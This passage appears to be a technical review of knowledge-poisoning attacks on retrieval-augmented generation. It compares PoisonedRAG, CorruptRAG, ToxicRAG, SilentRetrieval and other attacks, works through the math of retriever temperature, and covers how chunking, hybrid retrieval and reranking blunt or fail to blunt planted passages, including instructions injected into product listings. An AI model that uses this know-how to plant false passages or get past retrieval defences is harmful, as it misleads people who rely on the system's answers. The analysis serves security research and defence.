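When GPT-4o wrote the answers, the full method succeeded far more often than the others, and retrieval can't explain the difference. Passages written by GPT-4o alone filled almost as many places in the results (93% compared with 95%) but succeeded 30 percentage points less often. When DeepSeek or Qwen-Max wrote the answers, the full method had no consistent advantage over passages written by a single model.

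When k = 1, GPT-4o received only one passage, so it couldn't compare differently worded versions. The full method still beat the others by 27 to 33 points, which suggests that variety within the list wasn't the main cause. The method's individual passages were probably more convincing, perhaps because several language models had revised each one.

Li and colleagues also take the full method's better retrieval score as a sign of less repetition. But that score only measures how many poisoned passages were retrieved, so identical copies that ranked highly would score just as well.

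### Whether one passage is enough

Zhang and colleagues argue that PoisonedRAG works only when its passages outnumber the retrieved passages that support the correct answer. Some payloads on MS-MARCO changed most answers while holding fewer than two of the retrieved places on average. This result doesn't settle the question, because even two poisoned passages outnumber a single clean passage that gives the correct answer.

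The CorruptRAG attack uses a single passage that mentions the correct answer but presents it as out of date, so the passage also gives the language model a reason to distrust the clean evidence. One version uses a fixed template, and the other uses a language model to rewrite the template as more natural text. *ToxicRAG* extends the idea by adding an invented account of how the correct answer changed, attributed to a series of authorities.

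*ToxicRAG* compares these attacks with PoisonedRAG, with each attack limited to one passage per question. The tests used 100 questions per benchmark and retrieved the top five passages with the dense retriever MiniLM. The table gives the range of attack success rates across four language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The last column gives the share of Natural Questions queries for which a poisoned passage ranked first.

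| Attack | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 0.30–0.46 | 0.22–0.46 | 0.34–0.43 | 90% |
| CorruptRAG, template | 0.47–0.58 | 0.39–0.49 | 0.28–0.45 | 85% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten | 0.73–0.77 | 0.55–0.63 | 0.58–0.62 | 74% |
| ToxicRAG | 0.86–0.91 | 0.74–0.80 | 0.61–0.63 | 47% |

PoisonedRAG's passages ranked first most often but changed the fewest answers on Natural Questions and HotpotQA. In the original study, which used five passages, its success rate was above 0.9 on all three benchmarks. The studies used different language models and retrievers, but the size of the drop suggests that PoisonedRAG's plain false claims depend heavily on repetition, much more than passages that explain away the correct answer do.

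The stores were very small, which made the test easier for the attacker in one respect. The Natural Questions store held only 115 to 127 clean passages for 100 questions, so most questions had about one relevant clean passage, and a single poisoned passage rarely had to compete with several that contradicted it. Poisoned passages written for other questions also filled much of the list. ToxicRAG passages held 47% of the top-five places on Natural Questions, or more than two per query, although the attacker had planted only one for each question. The results also come from single runs, and the attacks may not have been tested on exactly the same questions.

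Retrieval was harder on MS-MARCO, which had a larger store of 9,139 clean passages. ToxicRAG passages reached the top five for 66% of queries, compared with 88% for PoisonedRAG's. ToxicRAG's success rate of 61% to 63% was close to that 66% limit, so most of its failures on MS-MARCO were probably retrieval failures. Its default passage can run to 220 words and has no separate copy of the question. Extra variants might help ToxicRAG mainly by getting its passages into the top five more often, whereas PoisonedRAG seems to need them to change the answer.

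The experiment with added correct documents is a better test of whether poisoned passages must be a majority of the retrieved results to change an answer. With k = 5, a single poisoned passage could be retrieved alongside as many as four correct documents. When the store held five correct documents, the poisoned passage still changed the answers to 63.0% of the queries that retrieved it.

Chen and colleagues also raised k while planting a single passage against each fact. The share of queries that retrieved the passage rose from 75.7% at k = 5 to 95.1% at k = 20, but the success rate among those queries fell from 78.3% to 62.8%. The overall success rate, the product of the two, was about 59% at k = 5 and 60% at k = 20, because dilution almost cancelled out the increase in retrieval.

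Flooding is therefore not always necessary. One passage is enough for exposure if its anchor is good, and it can change the answer if its payload addresses the evidence against the false claim. Extra variants still raised success in the budget test, and they seem to matter most when each passage only asserts the claim.

### Splitting the claim between passages

Distributed poisoning depends on getting several passages into the top k. Pereira and colleagues tested a version in which five texts of about 120 words each give the false claim a different kind of support. For example, one blurs the difference between the correct and false answers, while another presents the false claim as background knowledge. Only about a fifth of each text supports the claim, so retrieving just one may achieve little. The higher scores needed to place second, third and later passages therefore matter more here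 than in an attack that can succeed with one passage.

The study also varied the number of databases, which changed the balance between clean and poisoned text. Compared with a single poisoned database, adding a second database with a clean copy of the dataset pushed the best poisoned passage down by 1.71 places on average and lowered attack success by 8.4 percentage points. Poisoning the second database as well moved the best poisoned passage back up by 1.60 places and raised attack success by 11.0 points.

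Together, these changes leave attack success only 2.6 points above the baseline. Two poisoned databases hold about twice as much clean and poisoned text as one, so the ratio of poisoned to clean text stays roughly the same, and so do the results. Poisoning the second database raised exposure by only 3.5 points. Most of the increase in attack success probably came from lists that already contained poisoned text and now contained more.

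The texts are also harder to recognise individually. Pereira and colleagues scored passages for signs of poisoning and classified most of the distributed text as normal, unlike the text from their earlier, direct attack. But the scoring gives the most points to sentences that state the false claim, so texts that mostly avoid stating it will score lower.

It's unclear whether splitting the claim works better than repeating it. The direct attack used for comparison also differed in its wording and in how much of each passage supported the false claim. A fair test, which Pereira and colleagues didn't run, would compare five planted passages that each make the whole claim with five that split it among them, using the same anchors and lengths.

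## How retriever sharpness changes the effect

An attacker can plant one passage that scores very high or several that score fairly high. Which works better depends partly on *sharpness*, or how strongly a difference in score changes a passage's weight, sampling probability or rank. The word can refer to three properties of a retrieval system, and each affects poisoning differently.

### Three meanings of sharpness

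*Training temperature* is the number that divides the similarity scores in a dense retriever's loss function. It shapes the vectors, but the finished retriever doesn't need it to rank passages. *Query-time temperature* divides the scores after a search, before a softmax turns them into weights that add up to 1. An operator can change it without retraining. *Steepness* is how quickly the scores fall from one rank to the next. It depends on the query, the store and the model, so nobody sets it directly.

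If passage i has score sᵢ and the query-time temperature is τ, its softmax weight is

wᵢ = exp(sᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / τ)

where the sum usually covers only the retrieved passages. The ratio of two weights depends only on the gap between the scores and on τ:

wᵢ / wⱼ = exp((sᵢ − sⱼ) / τ)

Making every gap five times smaller therefore has the same effect on the weights as making τ five times larger. The compressed model described earlier, which turned every score s into 0.7 + 0.2s, would produce the same weights at a temperature of 0.01 as the original model does at 0.05. Whether a temperature is sharp or flat therefore depends on how far apart the scores are.

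For inner-product scores, doubling the length of the query vector doubles every gap between scores, which has the same effect as halving the temperature.

### Why temperature cannot change a top-k list

Applying a softmax at any temperature τ above zero leaves the top-k list unchanged because it preserves the order of the scores. If passage i scores higher than passage j, so that sᵢ > sⱼ, dividing both scores by τ keeps them in order. So does the exponential function, because it always increases. The softmax then divides both results by the same positive sum, so wᵢ > wⱼ. Passages with equal scores get equal weights.

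Changing only the query-time temperature therefore cannot change exposure or the number of places that poisoned passages take. The proof assumes a fixed k and no random sampling. A system that kept every passage with a weight above 0.1 would be sensitive to temperature. In the running example with passage B planted, applying that rule to the top five would keep two passages at a temperature of 0.01 and all five at a temperature of 0.1.

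The temperature tested in some poisoning papers is the language model's decoding temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks the next word, not a setting of the retriever. Zou and colleagues raised it and found that PoisonedRAG worked as well as before. *Human-Imperceptible Retrieval Poisoning Attacks in LLM-Powered Applications* (2024) tested three language models at two temperatures, and the attack success rate stayed above 83%.

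### Where the weights affect the answer

In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, the language model reads the question with one retrieved passage at a time. Each passage z gives its own probability for an answer y to the question x, and the system averages them using the softmax weights:

p(y | x) ≈ Σ w(z) × p(y | x, z)

The RAG-Sequence version of the model averages the probabilities of whole answers, while RAG-Token averages again for every token, so different passages can supply different parts of an answer. The weights are proportional to the exponential of the inner product, with no temperature, which is equivalent to τ = 1.

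That setting can be very sharp for inner products. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's test with ANCE, optimised passages outscored passages filled with the query by 9 on average. At τ = 1, a gap of 9 would give the higher-scoring passage about 8,100 times the weight of the other. Training can also change the sharpness, because it adjusts the query encoder according to how much each passage helps the model generate the right tokens. *Robust Retrieval Augmented Generation for Zero-shot Slot Filling* (2021), which applies the same design to filling in missing facts, describes this as learning to give useful passages more weight.

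In RAG-Token, a passage with a small weight can still decide a word that the other passages make unlikely. In an example from the 2020 paper, the model writes a quiz question naming two novels. The passage about each novel had the most influence at the start of that novel's title. The influence then evened out across the passages, apparently because the language model could complete the title from memory. A poisoned passage might therefore only need to determine the first token or two of a false answer, though the paper didn't test this.

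Shi, Min and colleagues (2023), in *REPLUG*, also average the outputs from separate passages, but they take the softmax of cosine similarities. Their formula has no temperature at query time either. Since two cosines can differ by at most 2, no passage can have more than about 7.4 times the weight of another. Real lists are much flatter. In the running example, the gap between B and the last retrieved passage is 0.06, so B has only 6% more weight. (Shi and colleagues do use a temperature of 0.1 when they fine-tune the retriever, but not when they combine the outputs.)

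Most of the poisoning tests described so far use a simpler design, which Shi and colleagues mention as an alternative to theirs. The system pastes all k passages into one prompt and discards the scores, so the language model doesn't receive the margin by which each passage beat the cut-off. A higher score can still affect where a passage appears in the prompt if the system keeps the passages in ranked order, but query-time temperature has no effect.

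### Weights in the running example

The attacker plants either passage A, which scores 0.67, or passage B, which scores 0.72. In both cases, the retriever also returns four clean passages, which score 0.71, 0.69, 0.68 and 0.66. The table gives the poisoned passage's softmax weight among the five in each case.

| Query-time temperature | Weight of B (ranked first) | Weight of A (ranked fourth) |
|---|---|---|
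| 0.01 | 0.70 | 0.015 |
| 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.20 |

At a temperature of 1, which REPLUG's formula effectively uses, the two passages have almost the same weight. At 0.01, B has about 46 times the weight of A, although their scores differ by only 0.05.

Suppose the language model always gives the false answer when it reads the poisoned passage and the correct answer when it reads a clean one. The system's most likely answer is then false only if the poisoned weight exceeds one half. B passes that point when the temperature is below about 0.02, and A never does. Real clean passages often don't contain the answer, so a smaller weight could be enough to make the false answer the most likely one.

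Lowering the temperature always increases the weight of the top passage. This helps an attacker with a positive lead margin, who gets all the weight as the temperature approaches zero. An attacker without one eventually loses all influence, but may gain some first. While a passage's score is above the list's average, calculated with the current weights, lowering the temperature increases its weight. The scores in A's list average 0.682 with equal weights, so A loses weight from the start. The second-place passage, which scores 0.69, has a weight of 0.20 at equal weights, 0.22 at a temperature of 0.05 and 0.11 at 0.01. A poisoned passage in that position would do best with moderate sharpness.

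Sharp weighting could change how some of the attacks compare. With one poisoned passage per question, ToxicRAG changed many more Natural Questions answers than PoisonedRAG in an ordinary prompt, although its passages ranked first much less often. Sharp weighting would give ToxicRAG's passages little weight whenever a clean passage scored clearly higher.

### Trading copies for score

The same formula shows how many copies make up for a lower score. If m copies of a passage all score s, their exponentials add up to

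m × exp(s / τ) = exp((s + τ ln m) / τ)

Against the same clean passages, m copies of a poisoned passage carry the same total weight as a single copy that scores τ ln m higher. This follows from the softmax, but no experiment has measured whether answers match this prediction.

| Query-time temperature | Two copies are worth | Five copies are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.007 | 0.016 |
| 0.05 | 0.035 | 0.080 |
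| 0.1 | 0.069 | 0.161 |
| 1 | 0.693 | 1.609 |

A small rise in score has more effect than several copies when weighting is sharp, but the number of copies matters more when weighting is flat. At a temperature of 1, doubling the number of copies has the same effect as raising cosine similarity by 0.69, far more than an attacker could usually gain by rewording a passage.

Extra copies have weight only if they enter the top k, and each one that enters pushes out another passage. As shown earlier, flooding the running example with copies of A gets only two of them into the top five. Their combined weight is 0.03 at a temperature of 0.01, 0.29 at 0.05 and 0.34 at 0.1. A single copy of B has weights of 0.70, 0.32 and 0.26 at the same temperatures. The attacker therefore does better with B at the two lower temperatures and with the two copies of A at 0.1.

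The exchange rate alone predicts a crossover at a temperature of about 0.072, where a second copy offsets the 0.05 difference in score. The actual crossover is at about 0.058. The second copy of A does slightly better than predicted because it also pushes the clean passage scoring 0.66 out of the list, while planting B leaves that passage in.

A paraphrase that scores below the best variant adds less weight than an exact copy of that variant would. In the earlier flooding example, four variants entered the list with scores of 0.74, 0.73, 0.72 and 0.70. At a temperature of 0.05, they have the combined weight of about 2.9 copies of the best variant. At 0.01, they have the weight of only about 1.5 copies, so most of the benefit of the extra variants disappears.

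### Sampling passages instead of ranking them

A system can also draw passages at random, using the weights as probabilities. The top-k proof doesn't apply here, because the temperature affects which passages the language model is likely to receive.

Suppose the system draws twice from the five retrieved passages and may draw the same one both times. With B in the list, the chance that neither draw is poisoned is 9% at a temperature of 0.01 and 55% at 0.1. With A instead, the chances are 97% and 68%. A higher temperature reduces the risk from a poisoned passage that ranks first but increases the risk from one that ranks low.

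Flatter sampling also makes it more important to select the top k first. If the retriever sampled from an entire store in which 2.68 million other passages all scored 0.30, those passages would together have about 600 times B's weight at a temperature of 0.05, so nearly every draw would return irrelevant text. At 0.01, their combined weight would be negligible.

The experiment that comes closest to testing these ideas is in *ReliabilityRAG* (2025), which presents a defence for systems that search the web. The defence repeatedly samples documents with weights that depend on their rank. In the standard version, each weight is a fixed fraction γ of the one above it, so the document at rank i has a weight proportional to γ^(i − 1). This matches a softmax over scores that fall in equal steps, with a smaller γ corresponding to a lower temperature. But because the weights depend only on rank, they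 don't reflect how far a document's score is ahead of the next one's.

When the researchers replaced this scheme with linearly decreasing weights, the defence became slightly more robust, which they attribute to the highest-ranked documents getting a smaller share of the weight. More rounds of sampling also made the defence more robust, but helped little when the malicious document ranked first, because it still had a large weight. Both results agree with the derivation. However, the weights came from the order of Google Search results, so we can't tell from this experiment how the temperature of a softmax over retriever scores would affect poisoning.

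### What training temperature does to the vectors

Developers usually train a dense retriever on pairs of matching texts, such as a question and a passage that answers it. For each question, the model also scores *negatives*, which are passages that belong to other questions or that a search has found to be similar but wrong. The usual contrastive loss, called InfoNCE, is

L = −ln [ exp(s⁺ / τ) / (exp(s⁺ / τ) + Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / τ)) ]

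where s⁺ is the score of the matching passage and each sⱼ is the score of a negative. Training lowers the loss by raising s⁺ and pushing the negatives away from the question.

Wang and Liu (2020), in *Understanding the Behaviour of Contrastive Loss*, worked out how this push is divided among the negatives. The share for negative j is

rⱼ = exp(sⱼ / τ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ / τ)

which is a softmax over the negatives alone. Suppose four negatives score 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. The highest-scoring one, known as the hardest negative, gets 29% of the push at a temperature of 1, 38% at 0.3, 86% at 0.05 and over 99.9% at 0.01. Wang and Liu prove that the distribution always becomes more concentrated as the temperature falls, unless all the negatives have the same score.

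They also trained image models at different temperatures. On CIFAR100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes, a lower temperature spread the vectors more evenly but also pushed apart pictures in the same class. The average similarity within a class fell from 0.34 at a temperature of 1 to 0.10 at 0.07. Classification accuracy was highest at a temperature of 0.3, where it reached 56.4%, compared with 51.8% at 0.07 and 48.3% at 1.

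Text models usually need lower temperatures than these. *Conventional Contrastive Learning Often Falls Short* (2025) describes 0.01 as common practice for dense retrievers, and *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) reports that developers often use 0.01 or 0.05. In *Advancing Vietnamese Information Retrieval with Learning Objective and Benchmark* (2025), retrieval quality fell significantly as the training temperature rose from 0.1 to 0.4. But very low temperatures made the vectors too compact or unstable in *Isotropy-Optimized Contrastive Learning for Semantic Course Recommendation* (2026), a small study that got its best recommendations at 0.05.

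One reason for the difference may be where training starts. Vectors from a pretrained language model lie in a narrow cone, as *SimCSE* (2021) explains, so all the negatives begin with similar scores. *Towards Better Understanding of Contrastive Sentence Representation Learning* (2024) measured the hardest negative's share of the weight in BERT. The hardest negative got a large share only at very low temperatures before contrastive training, but a temperature of 0.05 was low enough after training had spread the vectors out.

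### Why a low temperature can produce a narrow range of scores

Wang and Liu found that a low temperature spreads vectors out, whereas E5's developers say that it squeezes their cosine scores together. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2022) trained E5 at 0.01 in *Text Embeddings by Weakly-Supervised Contrastive Pre-training*, and the finished models rank passages by plain cosine. In *Embeddings and Cosine Similarity*, the Hugging Face user karmiq compared "cat" with "mouse", "house" and "clock". A multilingual E5 model gave cosines of 0.87 to 0.90, while a MiniLM model gave 0.04 to 0.31. One of E5's developers replied that the difference came from E5's lower training temperature, since models like MiniLM use 0.05 by default, and that the lower temperature improved ranking in their preliminary experiments.

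Both claims could be true. At a temperature of 0.01, a matching passage that scores 0.05 higher than a negative has an exponential term in the loss about 148 times as large. At 0.05, it would need to score 0.25 higher for the same ratio. A text model whose vectors start in a narrow cone can therefore reach a low loss at 0.01 without spreading them far. Wang and Liu's lowest temperatures were several times higher, and image networks may not start with such a narrow cone. This is only a possible explanation, since E5 and MiniLM also differ in their training data and much else, and Wang and colleagues did not compare temperatures in their paper.

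A low training temperature could make attacks harder or easier. If it spreads queries out, a single passage is less likely to be close to many of them. The spread might also weaken flooding, because texts with similar meanings would have less similar vectors and a paraphrase would lose more of the original's score. If a low temperature instead leaves all the vectors in a narrow cone, unrelated queries will remain close together, which Ben-Tov and Sharif associate with easier attacks.

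The choice of negatives probably matters as much as the temperature. Few negatives are likely to repeat the question, so pushing harder on the hardest ones may not teach the model to reject passages that copy it. Some developers also search for hard negatives directly. ANCE does this repeatedly during training, according to *Calibrating Document-Local Boundaries for Contextual Chunk Retrieval* (2026), and E5's fine-tuning used seven mined negatives per example. When Wang and Liu restricted the loss to the hardest negatives, temperature had much less effect on how evenly the vectors spread.

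E5 also adds the label "query:" to questions and "passage:" to stored text, so a copied question doesn't have exactly the same vector as the user's question. Wang and colleagues found these labels important for some collections that contain paraphrases of the query. The labels might lower a query anchor's score regardless of temperature.

### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment seems to vary a retriever's temperature, either in training or at query time, and measure the effect on poisoning. Existing studies, such as *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026), compare corpus poisoning across finished models, which differ in size, training data and architecture as well as temperature. *RAGPart & RAGMask* (2025) reports that multilingual E5 and GTE-large took more optimisation steps to attack than other models. This could suggest that a low training temperature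 makes a retriever harder to attack, but the paper attributes the extra steps to those models being stronger, and Ben-Tov and Sharif's results for anisotropic models suggest the opposite.

To test the effect of training temperature properly, researchers would train several copies of one retriever at temperatures from about 0.01 to 0.2, keeping the starting model, data, negatives and number of steps the same. Each temperature would need several runs to separate its effect from chance. The researchers would then plant the same copied questions and false answers for every version, along with passages optimised separately against each one using equal computing time. They would need to report exposure together with nDCG on the clean store, because a temperature that ruins ordinary search could also change exposure. They would also need to divide the margins by the typical gap between neighbouring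 clean scores, because raw margins wouldn't be comparable between versions. Further runs could add copied questions to the negatives to show whether a low temperature helps the model learn to reject them.

Testing query-time temperature would take much less compute, because it needs no retraining. Researchers could take a system that averages outputs, as REPLUG does, and compare one high-scoring poisoned passage with several lower-scoring copies at temperatures from 0.01 to 1. Exposure should stay exactly the same at every temperature, which would help check the set-up. If the derivation holds for real answers, the single passage should have the higher attack success rate at low temperatures and the copies should have it at high ones, crossing over near the temperature where τ ln m equals the difference in score.

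## What chunking, hybrid retrieval and reranking do to the margin

The margins discussed so far come from one retriever scoring whole passages. Many pipelines also split documents before indexing them, combine two retrievers, or rescore the results with a slower model. An advantage under one scoring function may not hold under another, so each of these stages can shrink a poisoned passage's margin, but it can also leave the margin unchanged or increase it.

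How much of a poisoned passage's margin survives a change of retriever depends on why the passage scored highly. In *SilentRetrieval*, Qian (2026) starts with a clean passage that already ranks first for the question, edits it using Contriever's gradients, and adds a sentence with the false claim. With one such passage per question planted among 361,000 Natural Questions passages, poisoned text reached Contriever's top ten for 84.6% of questions. The same passages reached the top ten for 72.8% of questions with DPR, 67.3% with BGE-base and 57.2% with a commercial model from Cohere. Unlike the token strings of Zhong and colleagues, which hardly transferred to other retrievers, Qian's passages are readable text about the right subject. That probably explains why other retrievers also score them highly.

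MIRAGE gives similar results for an attacker who has neither the target retriever nor its users' queries. Chen and colleagues optimised documents against OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, and the documents reached the top five for 75.1% of queries when the retriever used a different model, BGE-m3.

### Splitting the anchor from the payload

Chunking cuts documents into short pieces that the retriever scores separately. A poisoned passage shorter than one chunk can enter the index whole. A longer one may be split between the query anchor and the payload. The chunk with the anchor then scores well but contains no false claim, and the chunk with the payload has to reach the top k on its own wording.

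If chunking separates a payload from its anchor, a payload that answers the question can still rank fairly well, since PoisonedRAG's payloads often reached the top five without their anchor. Splitting would hurt the ranking of off-topic instructions much more, because Chang and colleagues' instructions never reached the top five without an anchor.

Chunking doesn't always matter much. In the 432-pipeline study by Pereira and colleagues, neither chunk size nor overlap was among the five settings with the largest effects on exposure, so each changed exposure by no more than about four percentage points on average.

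*When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, a study from June 2026, reports much larger effects. It measures the damage from chunking with a *signal retention rate*, which compares the best chunk's similarity to the query with that of the whole document:

retention = max s(q, chunk) / s(q, document)

On 100 documents for Natural Questions, the median for PoisonedRAG was 0.32 with 128-character chunks (roughly 20 words) and about 0.7 with 512-character chunks. The study uses about 0.7 as the level a chunk needs to get through reranking reliably.

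These figures are hard to reconcile with PoisonedRAG's design. Its black-box passages open with the question, and Natural Questions queries average 48 characters. The first 128-character chunk should contain the whole question and little else, so it should score at least as high as the full passage, giving a rate of 1 or more. A typical passage is about forty words and would fit in one 512-character chunk, making the rate exactly 1. The study may have used longer documents than the original attack.

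### How far existing attacks fall

The study's main experiment compares two pipelines. One has only a retriever and a language model, and the other also chunks documents and reranks the results. The experiment covers Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO, and uses six language models to write the answers. Two of the attacks, PoisonedRAG and The RAG Paradox, need no access to the models. Joint-GCG optimises text against a retriever and a language model together. The table gives the range of attack success rates, measured on final answers.

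| Attack | Retriever only | With chunking and reranking |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 84–93% | 12–17% |
| The RAG Paradox | 85–94% | 14–24% |
| Joint-GCG | 88–96% | 27–37% |
| Adapted attack | 90–96% | 89–96% |

Accuracy recovered as the attacks failed. Under the PoisonedRAG attack on Natural Questions, Qwen3-Max answered 34% of questions correctly with the simple pipeline and 58% with the full one, the same as without any attack. This suggests that the poisoned text rarely reached the language model.

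The adapted attack lost almost none of its effectiveness. Its objective rewards high scores from both a retriever and a reranker, favours text that stays on the query's subject, and penalises changes in score when the chunk boundaries move. Each chunk is meant to contain both the question's subject and the false answer, so that the text on either side of a split can still mislead the model. The attacker doesn't know the exact chunking settings but has open models with the same architecture as the target's retriever and reranker. PoisonedRAG's black-box attacker has no such models, so the table compares attackers with very different resources.

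Chunk size still affected the adapted attack, which succeeded about 80 to 86% of the time with 128-character chunks and around 90% with 512-character ones. The success rate fell to between 70 and 77% when the system used small chunks with *late chunking*, which encodes the whole document before dividing it, so each chunk's vector reflects the surrounding text as well as its own words.

Because the experiment adds chunking and reranking together, we can't tell how much each contributed to the fall. The study also removed parts of the adapted attack's objective, which might have helped separate them. With GPT-4o writing the answers, optimising only for the retriever gave a success rate of 14.2%. Removing one term at a time gave 55.8% without the reranker term, 43.4% without the coherence term and 61.3% without the boundary term. The reranker term is described in the text as the most important,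 but in these figures removing the coherence term had a larger effect.

### Fusing two rankings

Hybrid retrieval tests a passage under two scoring functions at once. One common way to merge the rankings is *reciprocal rank fusion*, which gives a passage points for its position in each list and adds them up:

score(d) = Σ 1 / (60 + rank of d)

The constant 60 is a conventional choice, and a passage missing from a list gets nothing for it.

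| Passage | Dense rank | BM25 rank | Fused score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned, optimised for the dense retriever | 1 | Absent | 0.0164 |
| Poisoned, with a few query words | 1 | 40 | 0.0264 |
| Clean | 5 | 5 | 0.0308 |
| Poisoned, opening with the question | 1 | 1 | 0.0328 |

Fusion discards the size of the margin. A poisoned passage that ranks first in the dense list gets 1/61 (0.0164) from that list, whether it leads by 0.30 or by 0.001. If BM25 doesn't return it, it ranks below even a clean passage that is 61st in both lists, which scores 0.0165. Five clean passages that rank 61st or better in both lists will keep it out of the top five.

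Fusion works against passages that have an advantage under only one retriever. A passage that copies the question avoids this problem because it tends to rank well in both retrievers' lists. This fits the results of Sung and colleagues, whose passages reached a hybrid retriever's top ten for every SciFact query.

### The Security Stack Exchange experiment

Some hybrid systems mix scores instead of ranks. Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, rescales the dense and BM25 scores for each query to run from 0 to 1, then combines them:

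score = α × dense + (1 − α) × BM25

Here the size of the margin still matters. Suppose α is 0.7 and a poisoned passage has a dense score of 1, the maximum, and a BM25 score of 0. Its total is 0.70, so it loses to a clean passage with a dense score of 0.8 and a BM25 score of 0.6, which totals 0.74. If the poisoned passage had a larger dense lead before rescaling, the clean passage's rescaled dense score might drop to 0.6. The clean passage would then total 0.60, and the poisoned passage would win.

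Thornton ran 50 attacks on 67,941 question-and-answer documents from Security Stack Exchange, a computer security forum. The attacker knows the kind of query to target and has the embedding model or a substitute for it. Each attack plants two documents, a mostly harmless one that links ordinary topics to the attack and another that carries the malicious instructions. *Co-retrieval* means both reach the top five for the target query. An attack succeeds overall only if the documents also stay hidden, appearing for fewer than 30% of harmless queries.

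| Optimised for | Store | Retrieval | Co-retrieval | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense score | Security forum, 67,941 documents | Dense | 38% | 6% |
| Dense score | Security forum, 67,941 documents | Hybrid | 0% | 0% |
| Dense score and BM25 | Security forum, sample of 2,000 | Hybrid | 100% | 20–44% |
| Dense score | Wikipedia, sample of 2,000 | Dense or hybrid | 100% | 0% |

Hybrid retrieval stopped co-retrieval completely at all three weights tested (0.3, 0.5 and 0.7). But when the attacker optimised for both scores, all 25 attacks got both documents into the top five. Thornton compares the 20 to 44% success rate of these joint attacks with the original attack's 38%, but only the 20 to 44% figure also requires the documents to stay hidden. By that stricter measure, the original attack succeeded 6% of the time against dense retrieval, so joint optimisation against hybrid retrieval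 did better than the original attack did without the defence.

The joint attack was also tested on a sample about 34 times smaller than the full forum, so it had fewer clean documents to outscore. The Wikipedia results suggest that this matters, since even attacks optimised only for the dense score achieved full co-retrieval there under hybrid retrieval. Hybrid retrieval can only push out a poisoned passage if suitable clean passages can replace it, and a small general store probably contains few passages about bypassing authentication that do well on both scores.

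The 0% figure also applies only to pairs of documents. With dense retrieval, at least one of the two reached the top five in 72% of attacks, but Thornton gives no equivalent figure for hybrid retrieval. Hybrid retrieval could therefore still have returned one of them in some attacks, and the document with the instructions might have been harmful on its own.

Adding keywords alone didn't defeat the hybrid retriever. Thornton tried 25 combinations of keyword density and mixing weight, with keywords making up as much as 15% of a document, and none achieved co-retrieval. Yet the jointly optimised documents contained all the query's words and always succeeded. The added keywords may have lowered the dense score, and the smaller store may have helped the joint attack. Thornton's documents were 300 to 350 tokens long, so BM25's length penalty would have hurt them more than a short passage that opens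 with the question.

### What a cross-encoder does differently

A *cross-encoder*, a common kind of reranker, takes the query and the passage as a single input and outputs one relevance score for the pair. It can relate each word of the query to each word of the passage, which a dense retriever can't do because it encodes the two texts separately.

A cross-encoder's score has no direct equivalent of a hub or an unusually long vector, so an attacker can't carry those advantages into reranking. But the model scores relevance, and a false answer can be just as relevant as a true one. Copying the query into the passage may also help the attacker, as it did with most of the ranking models in *ABNIRML*.

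Reranking replaces one cut-off with two, which can help a passage that the first retriever scores slightly too low. In the running example, a planted passage scoring 0.645 ranked sixth and just missed the top five. If the retriever instead passes ten candidates to a reranker that keeps five, the passage becomes a candidate, and the reranker could move it into the final five.

### SilentRetrieval under each pipeline

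Qian tested the SilentRetrieval passages with a hybrid retriever and with MiniLM-L6, a small cross-encoder. The attacker has full access to the dense retriever but at first ignores the other components. The last column gives the share of Natural Questions queries for which Llama 2 endorsed the false answer, as judged by GPT-4.

| Pipeline | Exposure, top five | Exposure, top ten | Attack success |
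|---|---|---|---|
| Dense only | 76.8% | 84.6% | 57.5% |
| Dense, then reranker | 62.4% | 73.2% | 46.8% |
| Hybrid | 68.1% | 79.2% | 52.3% |
| Hybrid, then reranker | 54.7% | 67.3% | 41.5% |

Each stage lowered exposure, and combining them lowered it most. The language model received the top five passages, so dividing attack success by exposure in the top five shows how often the poison worked once retrieved. This was between 75 and 77% in all four pipelines. The extra stages kept more poisoned passages out of the top five, but those that remained were about as effective.

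Larger rerankers blocked somewhat more. Exposure in the top ten was 68.9% with MiniLM-L12 and 68.4% with MonoT5-base, which has about ten times as many parameters as MiniLM-L6.

Qian then gave the attacker a reranker from the same family as the defender's and added its score to the objective. Exposure in the top ten rose from 73.2% to 79.4%, recovering about half of the loss from reranking. Against the hybrid retriever with reranking, an attacker who also optimised for word overlap raised exposure from 67.3% to 71.6%, recovering about a quarter of the loss. The attacker has fewer options when the text must satisfy three scoring functions and still read naturally.

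Chen and colleagues also tested MIRAGE with hybrid retrieval and cross-encoder reranking in supplementary experiments. Their main comparison with other attacks uses dense retrieval alone.

### When the reranker is a language model

A reranker can also be a general language model that orders a list of passages. Text that an attacker writes to influence a language model may then affect the ranking as well as the final answer.

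Yin, Wang and colleagues tested this in product search in *Can It Reach the Generator?* (2026). Their attacker adds text to a product listing that the system already retrieves, instead of planting a new passage. The pipeline retrieves ten listings with either BM25 or a dense retriever. The language model Qwen3-8B then reranks them and recommends three products from the top five.

The researchers first kept the ten retrieved listings fixed and attacked the one in tenth place. Adding the reranker raised the share of attacks that got the product recommended by 16.5 percentage points on average across seven attacks. Passing on only the top five listings reduced that gain by 4.6 points, so reranking still helped the attacker overall in this test.

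They then put the edited listings back into the store and ran the whole pipeline. The table shows results for listings that the reranker had placed tenth before the attack, averaged over the two retrievers. CORE-Review, CORE-Reason and TAP use a language model to refine the added text, and the three gradient-based attacks optimise tokens with full access to Qwen3-8B.

| Attack | Recommended, retrieval fixed | Full pipeline: top ten after retrieval | Full pipeline: top five after reranking | Full pipeline: recommended |
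|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed instruction | 43.5% | 59.3% | 20.5% | 14.8% |
| CORE-Review | 55.0% | 92.3% | 61.3% | 46.8% |
| CORE-Reason | 49.5% | 94.8% | 67.5% | 53.5% |
| TAP | 56.8% | 88.3% | 43.0% | 40.3% |
| Gradient-based (three attacks) | 1–2% | 71–77% | 2–5% | 1–2% |

The fixed instruction lost the most effectiveness when the test included retrieval. It tells the language model to ignore its task, and because this text is unrelated to the shopper's query, adding it makes the listing match the query less closely. CORE-Reason did better in the full pipeline than with retrieval fixed. Its added text tends to repeat the query several times, so it also works as a query anchor.

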